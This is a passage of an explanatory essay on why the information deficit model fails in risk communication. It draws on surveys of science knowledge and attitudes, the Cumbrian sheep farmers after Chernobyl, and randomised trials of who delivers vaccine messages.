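# The information deficit model and its failure in risk communication

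## What the information deficit model claims and how it can be tested

The information deficit model is the assumption that people do not share experts' views or act on them mainly because they lack knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will therefore change their views and actions. Writers on science communication also call it the knowledge deficit model or the deficit model, and most use the name as a criticism.

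Many drivers understand the warning against texting at the wheel but do not act on it. Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 licensed US drivers for the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Typing a text or email while driving was rated very or extremely dangerous by 93% of drivers, and 28% had done it at least once in the previous 30 days. Only about 7% rated it less dangerous, so at least a fifth of all drivers knew the danger and texted anyway. The true share may well be higher, since people tend to under-report conduct that others frown on.

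About 93% of drivers called drink-driving very or extremely dangerous, nearly the same share as for texting, but only 7% thought they might have driven over the legal limit in the past month. Drivers also expected different things of the police, with 63% expecting a drunk driver to get caught and 37% a texting one. This doesn't prove that fear of the police explains the difference in behaviour, since a phone is always to hand and a drink is not. But the reason can hardly be that drivers think texting is much safer.

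*Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a research agenda from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a stronger form of the model, in which a lack of information "fully explains" why people do not accept scientific claims, act on them or support policies consistent with them. The committee calls this wrong, and few people would defend the word "fully". The weaker version, in which missing knowledge is the main reason but not the only one, is harder to dismiss and more worth testing.

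### Three claims in one

The committee's definition joins three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The model's oldest claim is that people who know more science will think better of it. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) quote a slogan that sums this up in *The lure of rationality*, "To know science is to love it". British researchers, who did much to define the model, ran some of the first tests of this claim using national surveys. In such surveys, researchers give people a short science quiz, ask what they think of science, and check whether those who score higher also think better of it. The results can show that knowledge and approval go together, but not which causes the other, because people who like science also read more of it.

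A different claim is that hazard information leads people to protect themselves. Hazard information means facts about a danger, such as how likely and severe it is, whom it affects and what reduces it. A quiz about atoms and antibiotics has almost no bearing on this claim. Testing it requires an experiment in which some people receive the hazard information and others do not. Researchers then check what both groups did, preferably by observing them rather than asking them.

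The claim about policy covers both policy preferences, which are what people say government should do, and official decisions, which are what government does. People's preferences can also differ from their own conduct. In the AAA survey, 83% of drivers wanted the law to forbid hand-held phone calls at the wheel, and 32% had been on such a call in the past month, so at least one driver in seven supported banning something they had recently done. This need not be hypocrisy, since someone who knows how hard a ringing phone is to ignore has a good reason to want a rule. Researchers can test how information affects preferences with an experiment inside an opinion survey. Its effect on official decisions is much harder to test, because a legislature passes a given law once, under pressure from lobbyists, elections and events, and researchers can't compare it with an identical legislature that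 lacked the information. They have to reconstruct who knew what and when, or find a setting with many similar officials and give the information to some of them at random. In 2017 the National Academies described the evidence on how science communication affects policy decisions as "sparse".

Treating the model's claims as one has misled its critics as well as its adherents. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, object that the standard evidence against the model concerns only attitudes, showing that textbook knowledge is weakly related to approval of science. That is a poor reason to stop telling people about risks. Besley and Yeo hold that well-designed messages, including one-way messages, can change beliefs and feelings when they cover risks and benefits, what other people do, whether the audience can act, and whether the source deserves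 trust. They add that such changes often accompany changes in behaviour, a weaker claim than that they cause them. Yeo also co-wrote *The lure of rationality*, so the objection does not come from a partisan of the model.

### From message to outcome

A warning makes people safer only through a series of steps, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose a county writes to householders about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. A householder has to receive the letter, understand it, believe it and intend to act on it. To act, she needs a contractor, money for a ventilation fan, and the right to alter the house. She then has to have the fan installed. Finally, the house must have had enough radon to matter, and the fan must reduce it.

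Psychologists have drawn up longer lists. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises William McGuire's list of twelve steps, which include learning how to do what the message recommends, remembering it later, and finding the result rewarding enough to continue. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. For emergencies, *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) gives six stages: people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, personalise it (conclude that it is about them), decide what to do and do it. Listeners can also understand the same warning differently, with one taking a 50% probability to mean "almost certain" and another taking it to mean "unlikely".

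According to Mileti and Peek, people go through such a list again with each new message and look for confirmation in between. Conflicting messages can even lead people to take more action than anyone recommended. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as the authorities had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

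Information also matters at later stages. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews research in which people responded more readily when a warning included exactly what to do and how. Such guidance can give people an efficacy belief, the belief that an action would work and that they can carry it out. A letter that states only that radon kills doesn't provide this guidance.

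Suppose the county writes to 1,000 householders, of whom 600 believe the letter, 300 intend to fit a fan, and 150 fit one. If a better letter convinced 900 people and half still dropped out at each later step, 225 would fit a fan. If the county instead kept the old letter and sent a free contractor to everyone who intended to act, as many as 300 could end up with a fan, though nobody would be better informed. The drop from 300 to 150 is the intention–behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they then do. Researchers have measured this gap for real risks.

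The county can't attribute all 150 fans to the letter either, because some householders would have fitted one without it. If 50 out of 1,000 similar householders who got no letter fitted a fan, the letter accounts for 100 fans. If 140 did, it accounts for 10. The county can't tell these cases apart by counting only the fans fitted after the letter.

### Measuring the effect

The design of a study matters because a correlation, a tendency of two things to vary together, can have several explanations. Zhang and Steinbach found, for example, that drivers who see more bad driving in their neighbourhood report more bad driving of their own. They may be copying their neighbours, people who speed may like to think that everybody does, or the local roads may encourage speeding.

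A randomised trial avoids this difficulty by assigning people at random to receive the information or not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in income, caution and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is caused by the information. In the radon example, the group given the letter had 150 fans per 1,000 householders and the other group had 50, so the effect is 10 percentage points (15% minus 5%). It is also correct to say that the letter tripled the number of fans, though this sounds more impressive.

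These 10 points are the average effect of being offered the information, across everyone the county wrote to, including those who threw the letter away. If only 400 of the 1,000 opened it, and it did nothing for the rest, then the 100 extra fans all belong to those 400 people, an effect of 25 points among readers. An official deciding whether to pay for the postage needs the 10-point figure. Researchers should not compare people who opened the letter with people who did not, because those who open letters from the county probably also look after their houses.

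When the outcome is a score, such as worry on a scale from 1 to 7, researchers often report a standardised effect, written *d*. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If informed people average 4.3, uninformed people average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of the informed group score above the uninformed average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

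For yes-or-no outcomes, many studies instead report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the share of people with it divided by the share without it. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. It is easy to misread because the same ratio can mean a large or small change in the share of people who act, depending on the baseline, the share who would have acted anyway. If 30% of people act without information, their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.86, which means 46% of people act. If only 3% act without information, an odds ratio of 2 raises that share to about 6%.

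| Share acting without information | Share acting at an odds ratio of 2 | Gain in percentage points | Extra people per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.8 | 28 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 82 |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 | 162 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 47 |

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger or more precise ones. This estimate is more stable than the result of any single study, but it covers only what the studies measured. If most of them measured people's intentions and few measured behaviour, the estimate mainly describes intentions.

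### Why the model persists

Many scientists still hold the model, though they have heard for decades that it is too simple. Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* cites a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which 84% called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science. Science communicators often say that their field has moved from "deficit" to "dialogue". Trench doubts this in *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models* and finds that the deficit model is still the default in many scientific bodies.

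Simis and colleagues offer four explanations for why the deficit model persists. First, scientists are trained to change their minds when the evidence changes, and they expect others to do the same. Second, few scientists study communication. Third, many see the public as a group that excludes them. When the team asked scientists at a large US university what "the public" brought to mind, about three quarters of the coded answers described a group to which the respondent did not belong, and 18% were disparaging ("Most people are idiots", wrote one). Fourth, the model appeals to policymakers because it blames a single cause, ignorance, which existing schools can address, whereas nobody knows how to create trust through legislation.

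The team found that scientists who think well of the social sciences are less inclined to the model, but the link was weak, the study covered only one university and one topic (nanotechnology), and all the factors together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in answers. *Scientist versus nonscientist* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) gives some support to the idea that scientists see the public as outsiders. American science and engineering students who identified as scientists agreed more with the model, partly because they looked down on nonscientists, and the pattern faded among students who saw little threat to science from outside.

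The model's appeal to officials is easier to see. *Behavioural and structural interventions in cancer prevention* observes that educational programmes demand little political commitment and that the public tends to receive them well. A leaflet offends far fewer people than a tax or a ban.

Another explanation, less flattering to the critics, is that the model is sometimes right. According to the 2017 report of the National Academies, a focus on knowledge alone is "often" insufficient, and Simis and colleagues say that knowledge can affect attitudes, though trust and prior leanings frequently matter more. Evidence that information is insufficient does not show that it is useless. A campaign to tell American drivers that texting is dangerous could convince at most seven or eight in a hundred, because the rest already believe it. Information can matter more with radon, which has no colour or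 smell, because householders who have never heard of it cannot decide whether to act. In the invented county, the letter alone led to 100 extra fans, and a free contractor might have added 150 more. Without the letter, the contractor would have had few houses to visit beyond the 50 whose owners already knew.

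## Surveys of scientific knowledge and support for science

The belief that people who know more science will support it became a research programme in Britain after *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. It is usually called the Bodmer report, after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. In a retrospective with the same title, Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall that British scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years and that the Society wanted something done about public ignorance and indifference.

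Bodmer's group expected better understanding of science to make industry more competitive and to improve public and private decisions, including decisions about diet, smoking, vaccination and safety at home. For example, the group cited the epidemiologist Richard Peto's estimate that, of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, one will be murdered, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking. It asked how many people realised this.

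They did not promise that informed people would agree with scientists, and wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer". But they also cited a 1982 American survey in which 49% of the people most interested in and knowledgeable about science wanted more federal money for research as a priority, compared with 25% of the least attentive group. They concluded that scientists needed to explain better what basic research is for. Critics would soon attack this move from a correlation to a remedy.

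The group also asked the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds British social science, to find out whether people who understand more science use it in their personal decisions. The Council paid for a research programme, and Jane Gregory recounts on the science news site SciDev.Net that researchers surveyed the British public's scientific knowledge and attitudes in 1988. Such surveys could not show what people did with their knowledge.

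### Where the name came from

The name "deficit model" seems to have come from inside that programme. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) found a 1993 footnote in which the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote that he had first used the name in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Nerlich did not have the draft, so the date relies on Wynne's account from five years later. A 1988 article by Wynne and Robin Millar describes the idea that a better-informed public would think more highly of scientists and pay more for research, but the passages Nerlich quotes do not include the name.

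The earliest printed use that she quotes word for word is by the physicist John Ziman, who had presented the programme's first results in London in April 1990. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, wrote that "a simple deficit model", which attributes everything to public ignorance, could not explain many of those results. He had helped produce the 1985 report as a member of Bodmer's group, and he was also among the first to reject the model in print.

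Other attributions are weaker. Some writers credit a 2001 article by Wynne, but it came ten years after Ziman's and, according to Nerlich, does not use the label. Others point to a 1983 article on scientific literacy by the American political scientist Jon Miller. Nerlich had only skimmed it, and in the passage she picked out, Miller warns against equating inattention to science policy with ignorance. A reader told Nerlich that the term appears in Wynne's 1982 book on a British nuclear inquiry, but the reader had not been able to find the book. If the term is there, it is older than the Bodmer report.

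Nerlich also asks who supposedly held the model and what evidence there is that they did. Millar and Wynne mentioned the Bodmer report but took their example of the model from a book on power production, whose author blamed misplaced fears about energy on "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation". Nerlich found no endorsement of the model in the Bodmer report. That reading seems a little generous, given how Bodmer's group interpreted the American funding figures. But she has a point that critics named the model before there was systematic evidence that scientists believed it.

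The programme then split over method. Some teams ran surveys, while others talked to people about science in their own lives. Wynne, for example, studied Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) complain that critics came to treat the use of surveys as a sign of belief in the deficit model. (PUS stands for public understanding of science.) In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the model and called for more dialogue with the public, as the Royal Society notes in its 2026 report on the same subject.

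### The quiz and the attitude scale

Most of the surveys use some version of a quiz that Jon Miller and the British researcher John Durant developed with colleagues in 1988. An interviewer reads statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made", "lasers work by focusing sound waves" and "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", all of which are false, and the respondent answers "true", "false" or "don't know". Each correct answer earns a point. With six to ten items, luck affects the score a good deal, since someone who guesses every answer will get about half right. Willingness to guess also affects the score, and Bauer and colleagues note that women more often admit to not knowing.

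On an attitude scale, which has no correct answers, respondents say how strongly they agree with statements such as "overall, modern science does more harm than good", usually on a five-point scale. Researchers reverse the scores for statements unfavourable to science, then average all the scores. Someone who strongly disagrees with the statement above gets 5 points, and if she is neutral on the next one she gets 3, for an average of 4. Such broad statements are vague, because one person may be thinking of nuclear power and another of mobile phones. Averaging several items reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

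Researchers also have to measure knowledge of science separately from support for it. Jon Miller's 1983 definition of scientific literacy included an appreciation of the benefits of science, so nobody with a low opinion of science could count as fully literate. Bauer and colleagues point out that this makes a link between literacy and approval true by definition, when researchers should use the survey to test for one.

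### What 193 surveys found

The best-known summary of this work is *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008). They collected the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries, nearly all carried out between 1989 and 2004, and calculated 499 estimates of the link between knowledge and attitudes. Using the raw data let them include surveys that nobody had written up, which matters because journals tend to prefer striking results. It also let them adjust every estimate in the same way, by comparing people of the same age, gender and level of education. Educated people might both know more science and like it more, without the knowledge being what makes them like it.

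The average estimate was 0.08. This is a standardised coefficient, which means that a person whose quiz score was one standard deviation higher than another's had an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. For general knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. For particular technologies it varied widely, as can be seen by adding up the coefficients in their statistical model:

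| Subject of the quiz | Attitude towards | Estimated link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetic medicine | 0.22 |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Science and the environment | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |
| Biology and genetics | Science and the environment | 0.12 |

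The figures for genetic medicine and nuclear power do not differ reliably from 0.14. The figure for genetically modified food does, and Allum and colleagues treat it as showing no relationship. These surveys do not support the idea that teaching school science would persuade the public to accept genetically modified crops.

The slightly negative figure for the environment is harder to interpret. One sample item states that science will fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently, and many environmental scientists would disagree. A well-informed respondent who also disagreed would lower the estimated link between knowledge and approval, even though she might only be showing good judgement.

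Biology knowledge predicted attitudes to modified food better than general knowledge did. Allum and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge matters more when it is about the thing in question. One biology item, which states that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do, may show why. A shopper who believes this has a specific reason to worry about modified tomatoes, and learning that all tomatoes contain genes could remove it. Learning a fact about lasers would not. The link between biology knowledge and attitudes to modified food is still only 0.07, however, and learning about tomato genes will not sway a shopper who objects to modified food because they dislike large seed companies.

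### How small the link is

Suppose scores on a ten-item quiz have a standard deviation of two points, and attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 0.7. A coefficient of 0.14 then means that people who answer two more questions correctly have attitudes about 0.1 points more favourable on average. If the coefficient were a plain correlation and both scores followed bell curves, about 54 of every 100 people with above-average knowledge would have an above-average opinion of science, compared with 46 of every 100 with below-average knowledge. Knowledge would account for about 2% of the variation in attitudes.

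If the link between knowledge and attitudes were entirely causal, raising a whole country's knowledge by one standard deviation would raise the average attitude toward science by 0.14 standard deviations, less than the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. An increase in knowledge that large would be very hard to achieve.

Still, the link between knowledge and support for science may be stronger than it looks, because short quizzes measure knowledge badly and random measurement error usually makes a link look weaker than it is. The link also appears almost everywhere. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested it again using a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. Their estimate was 0.16, and the link was positive in every country except Morocco. Their measure of knowledge was crude, because the researchers had to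 use questions written for other purposes. It had only three items, one of which asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. It seems unlikely that such a crude measure would show a positive link in so many countries if no link existed.

Neither team claims that knowledge causes approval, and Sturgis and colleagues note that in some groups, such as conservatives and religious people, the link between the two is absent or negative on certain contested topics. Changes over time also give the model little support. Bauer and colleagues cite European surveys in which knowledge of science seems to have risen between 1992 and 2001 while interest in it fell, though interest is not the same as approval.

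Knowledge may also affect attitudes in ways that an average can hide. Bauer and colleagues report that opinions vary more among knowledgeable people, and that attitudes based on knowledge are harder to change. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were more likely to hold strong views, whether for or against. If teaching makes some people more supportive and others more hostile, the average may barely move even though many people have changed their minds.

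### Whether the surveys refute the model

The surveys are fairly strong evidence against the claim that people distrust science mainly because they don't know textbook science. They don't prove that facts fail to change minds, though critics often cite them as proof. They contain almost no evidence about whether a warning changes what people do, because hardly any of the quiz items concern a danger to the respondent and none of the attitude items covers behavior. Besley and Yeo are right about this, and right that blanket warnings against the "deficit model" discourage people from asking which information might help. Their case for well-designed messages needs a different kind of evidence.

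Others in the field drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2026. They proposed that science communicators give up persuasion and aim for "scientific empowerment", meaning people's ability to use science in their own lives and in public decisions. For this, people would need access to education and medical care, a sense that science is for people like them, and a say in how society uses it. In a future pandemic, for instance, governments would consult economists and ethicists as well as epidemiologists, and would help people examine the assumptions behind official advice.

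Scientists' values affect what they study and how much proof they demand, so a member of the public can disagree with them without being ignorant. For example, a parent whose child has an unusual illness may want to know how a vaccine will affect that child, when researchers have studied its effect on the whole population. Scientists have also been wrong, as when they rejected continental drift and the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. Attempts to persuade can also backfire. In one experiment, warning banners on false claims lowered people's trust in accurate claims as well.

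The parent's case is a good objection to a leaflet that answers the wrong question, but a weaker objection to persuasion itself, since a doctor who knew about the child's illness could still give the parent information that changed her mind. Past errors don't strengthen the objection much either, because someone has to decide today whether to vaccinate, and the current evidence is usually the best guide available.

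Besley and Yeo's commentary appeared on 1 July 2026, two days after they and two colleagues answered the proposal in a letter. They objected that persuasion is the study of how communication affects thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and that getting people to obey experts is only one use for it. A communicator might instead want people to consider scientific advice in light of their own interests, a goal that scientists in a recent survey rated above getting people to make decisions. The same research could help a community group bring its concerns to scientists by showing members that speaking up is normal, feasible and worthwhile.

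On that definition the two sides want much the same thing, and much of their dispute is about a word. But they disagree about whether persuasion has worked. Supporters of empowerment point out that doubt about vaccines and climate change has grown despite decades of persuasion. However, doubt might have grown faster if scientists had kept quiet. Judging persuasion this way is like judging the county's radon letter without a comparison group of householders who never got one. Defenders of persuasion reply that much of the messaging during the COVID-19 pandemic ignored what persuasion research had found. They may be right, but a theory is hard to test if its defenders can blame every failed campaign on bad design. Supporters of empowerment also did not offer a trial in which their approach led more people to protect themselves.

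People also disagree about what risk communication should achieve, and no trial can settle that. A householder may read the county's letter about radon, understand it fully and decide to spend her money on a new roof. The letter has failed if its aim was to reduce cancer, but it has succeeded if its aim was to help her make an informed choice. Informed choice is easier to accept as the aim for radon in her own house than for texting while driving, where other people bear much of the risk.

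## Trust in the messenger, from Cumbrian sheep farmers to vaccine campaigns

A householder may also ignore the county's radon letter because she doesn't trust the county. Perhaps its last letter was wrong, or she thinks it puts its budget before her health. Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, is about this kind of distrust.

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Nisbet (2026) recounts in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the government at first assured people there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North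 Wales for three weeks. With similar bans elsewhere, the restrictions covered more than four million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock.

The ministry's three-week forecast was reasonable given its assumptions. Once lambs stop eating caesium, they excrete it quickly enough to halve the level in their meat about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below 1,000 in about a week and below 500 in three, but only if the new grass was clean. Officials expected the soil to bind the caesium because research had found that lowland clay soils did. Hill soils are acidic and full of organic matter, which leaves caesium mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the ban began.

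The advice also suited hill farms badly. Officials told farmers to hold their lambs back until the caesium fell, but a hill farm has little good pasture, and lambs kept too long lose condition and fetch less. Farmers decide when to sell by weighing up the grass, prices, disease, the state of the breeding ewes and their need for cash, and for most of them the spring lambs are the only significant income of the year. From August a monitoring scheme let them sell again, but they had to give at least five days' notice, name the market and wait with the sheep for the inspectors. Any farmer could have told the ministry that there wasn't enough grass, even without knowing how caesium behaves in hill soil.

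Some farmers also wondered whether the caesium had come from Chernobyl. Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant that routinely released some radioactivity, stands on the coast below the hills, and a major fire at the neighbouring Windscale works in 1957 had released more. Scientists had measured radioactivity along the coast but never in the hills, so officials could not show that the pasture had been clean before May 1986.

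Wynne and his colleagues interviewed the farmers in the late 1980s. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), he argues that people's acceptance of scientific advice depends mainly on how far they trust the institutions and people giving it, and that this trust depends on the relationships and identities they feel are at stake. On this account, the farmers were judging the ministry as well as its statements about caesium. They had noticed that nobody consulted them, and they had heard experts make a confident forecast, get it wrong and fail to admit it. They were also used to work in which weather and markets upset most plans. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a local representative of the farmers' union: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

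If Wynne is right, more facts about caesium from the same ministry would have done little good.

### What one case can show

Interviews are a good way to find out why people disbelieve something, and one case is enough to refute a sweeping claim. The Cumbrian farmers knew things that the officials did not, and the forecast they doubted was wrong, so their case counts against the claim that people doubt official advice only out of ignorance.

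One case can't show how common such reasoning is, or how much each grievance contributed. The ministry was both high-handed and mistaken. The farmers would probably have distrusted it less if its forecast had come true, but nobody can say how much less, because there is no comparable case in which the ministry was just as high-handed and the lambs were clean by July. The interviews also took place after the forecast had failed, and people who feel let down may remember their early doubts as stronger than they were. The farmers didn't all think alike, either. According to Nisbet, some of the younger ones accepted the monitoring as a necessary evil that kept customers buying lamb.

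The case is also weak evidence about how trust affects protective action. The ban protected people who ate lamb, and farmers had to obey it whether or not they believed the ministry. There is no sign that farmers stopped complying when they lost confidence in the ministry.

### The same advice from different people

To separate the messenger from the message, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change who gives it. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, came close to this in Oakland, California. They recruited Black men, mostly in barbershops, and offered them $50 and a free ride to visit a clinic the researchers had set up. A computer randomly assigned each man a doctor from a group of six Black and eight non-Black men. At the clinic, he saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and selected which free tests he wanted. He then met the doctor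 and could change his mind. The visit was completed by 637 men.

When the men had seen only the doctor's photograph, they chose about the same number of tests whether or not the doctor was Black. After the conversation, men with a non-Black doctor took 53% of the four screenings on offer, and the share was 18 percentage points higher among men with a Black doctor. The gap was widest for tests that needed blood. About 62% of men with a Black doctor had the cholesterol test, compared with 36% of men with a non-Black doctor, which was almost exactly the share who had wanted it before the conversation. The doctors did the tests on the spot, so these figures measure what the men did. The men rated both groups of doctors equally highly, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

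The doctors were told to encourage every test but had no script, so what they said varied somewhat. Men were also more likely to raise other matters with a Black doctor. Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the result. If so, the Black doctors' advantage came partly from the conversations they could have with the men. With only fourteen doctors, one or two very persuasive ones could distort the averages, but the result held when the team left out the best Black doctor and the worst non-Black one.

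The team had already removed most of the other obstacles by making the tests free and paying for travel. They also offered some men money to have a flu vaccine. A Black doctor raised the share who had one by 10 percentage points, and a $10 payment raised it by 22.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) controlled the message much more tightly. They filmed ten actors reading a 40-second script about how well the flu vaccine works and how rarely it has side effects. Each actor read it once as a doctor, in a white coat and stethoscope, and once as a layperson, in a plain short-sleeved shirt. The viewers were 2,893 Black and White men without a college education who had not yet had that season's vaccine. Only Black men saw the layperson. Some other Black men saw a White doctor who added that the medical community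 may have broken their trust in the past.

The table gives the results for Black viewers. The ratings are standardised effects, and the intentions are points on a 0 to 100 scale of how likely the men said they were to get each vaccine.

| Who gave the message | Rating of the speaker | Rating of the message | Flu vaccine intention | COVID-19 vaccine intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black layperson, compared with Black doctor | −0.54 | −0.08 | +1.9 | +8.8 |
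| Black doctor, compared with White doctor | +0.18 | +0.14 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| White doctor who acknowledged past wrongs, compared with one who did not | +0.10 | +0.14 | +2.7 | +5.4 |

Five of these twelve differences are statistically significant at the 5% level: the layperson's −0.54 and +8.8, both ratings of the Black doctor, and the rating of the acknowledging doctor's message.

Viewers thought the man in the shirt much less qualified to give medical advice, yet his viewers were more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine, which the script did not mention. At least two weeks later, they were also 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had had a flu vaccine. This is the trial's closest measure of behaviour, but it deserves caution because it relies on the men's own reports, many of them never answered the second survey, and their intention to have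 the flu vaccine had hardly changed. The intention results are firmer, and the layperson's advantage was greatest among men who had never had a flu vaccine. Because every participant watched some version of the video, the trial can't show how any version compares with no message.

The doctor's race had different effects in the two trials. In Oakland, it changed what men did but not how they rated the doctor, while online it changed the ratings but had no clear effect on intentions. This may be because viewers can't ask a video questions or talk through a worry about needles with it. Either way, a campaign that chose its messengers by asking people whom they rate most highly could easily choose the wrong ones.

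### Political endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines

By October 2021 most unvaccinated American adults were Republicans, so a Republican messenger was an obvious choice. In a randomised trial, Larsen and colleagues made a 27-second advertisement from Donald Trump's comments about the vaccine in Fox News interviews and showed it to millions of YouTube users. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), their report of the trial, estimates that the advertisement led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received it, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. The campaign cost about $100,000, which was a dollar or less per vaccination according to WashU's *Study* (2023), a news release from Larsen's university.

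The estimate is uncertain, however. If the advertisement had done nothing, chance alone would have produced a rise this large about one time in ten, and most researchers would not count that as a finding. Then again, even a quarter of the estimated effect would mean about $4 per vaccination, which is very cheap. More importantly here, the trial measured the effect of running the advertisement but didn't test the same words from another speaker, so it can't show that Trump did better than a doctor would have.

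*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared messages from Trump and a public health expert among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to have it. The study measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and the messages differed as well as the speakers, since Trump made political claims while the expert gave facts.

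Trump's endorsement could also do harm. In an experiment from October 2020, before any vaccine was available, about two thirds of Americans who saw no endorsement intended to get vaccinated. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports that an endorsement from Trump lowered intentions by more than 9 points on average and widened the gap between supporters of the two parties. One from Anthony Fauci, a senior government doctor, raised intentions by 5.5 points without dividing the parties, and adding his endorsement to Trump's cancelled the harm. The later advertisement ran only in counties where fewer than half of people had been vaccinated, and by then many of the people Trump would have put off had presumably been vaccinated. A national campaign can't always choose its audience, so a messenger trusted by some viewers may put others off.

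### When trust matters little

Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviews the research on how trust affects people's sense of danger. He concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. He also warns that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause.

Trust seems to matter less to people who know a hazard for themselves. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) studied 91 participants and found that where people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it judged it less risky. Where people had knowledge of their own, trust and judged risk were unrelated.

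The finding has not held up well. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. On average, people who trusted the authorities one standard deviation more rated a risk 0.16 standard deviations lower. The link was slightly stronger where people felt well informed (0.18) than where they felt ignorant (0.15), whereas the earlier study had found the opposite. It also varied considerably between hazards, as one would expect from Siegrist's review.

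Control over the hazard may matter more than knowledge of it. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026) argues that trust in institutions becomes essential when somebody else, such as a factory employer, controls the danger, whereas people who choose their own risks rely more on their own skill and judgement. This would fit the Cumbrian farmers, who knew sheep thoroughly but had no control over the fallout or the rules. Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered more among people who felt they lacked control, but the difference was tiny (0.13 against 0.10) and they had not set out a precise test in advance.

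People can also trust an agency and still reject what it proposes. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese study of genetically modified food, reports that researchers noticed this in a Swedish referendum on a nuclear waste store. The risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg inferred that such people doubt whether the science itself is complete, a doubt that a friendlier spokesman would not resolve. He held that trust in the people in charge explains rather little about how dangerous something seems, and less than trust in the underlying science does.

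In all these surveys, trust in the authorities is associated with less worry. That is welcome if the hazard is under control. If it isn't, people who trust the regulator may see no need to protect themselves, so a campaign to raise confidence in the body that manages a hazard could reduce protective action. A warning depends instead on trust in whoever gives it, though in 1986 the Ministry of Agriculture both managed the fallout and informed people about it.

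### Choosing a messenger and repairing an institution

The evidence suggests that trust is hard to manufacture. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) brings together meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour. Programmes that tried to make an institution more trustworthy, for example by treating people more fairly, had little average effect on behaviour and ranked second from last among eight kinds of social and structural intervention.

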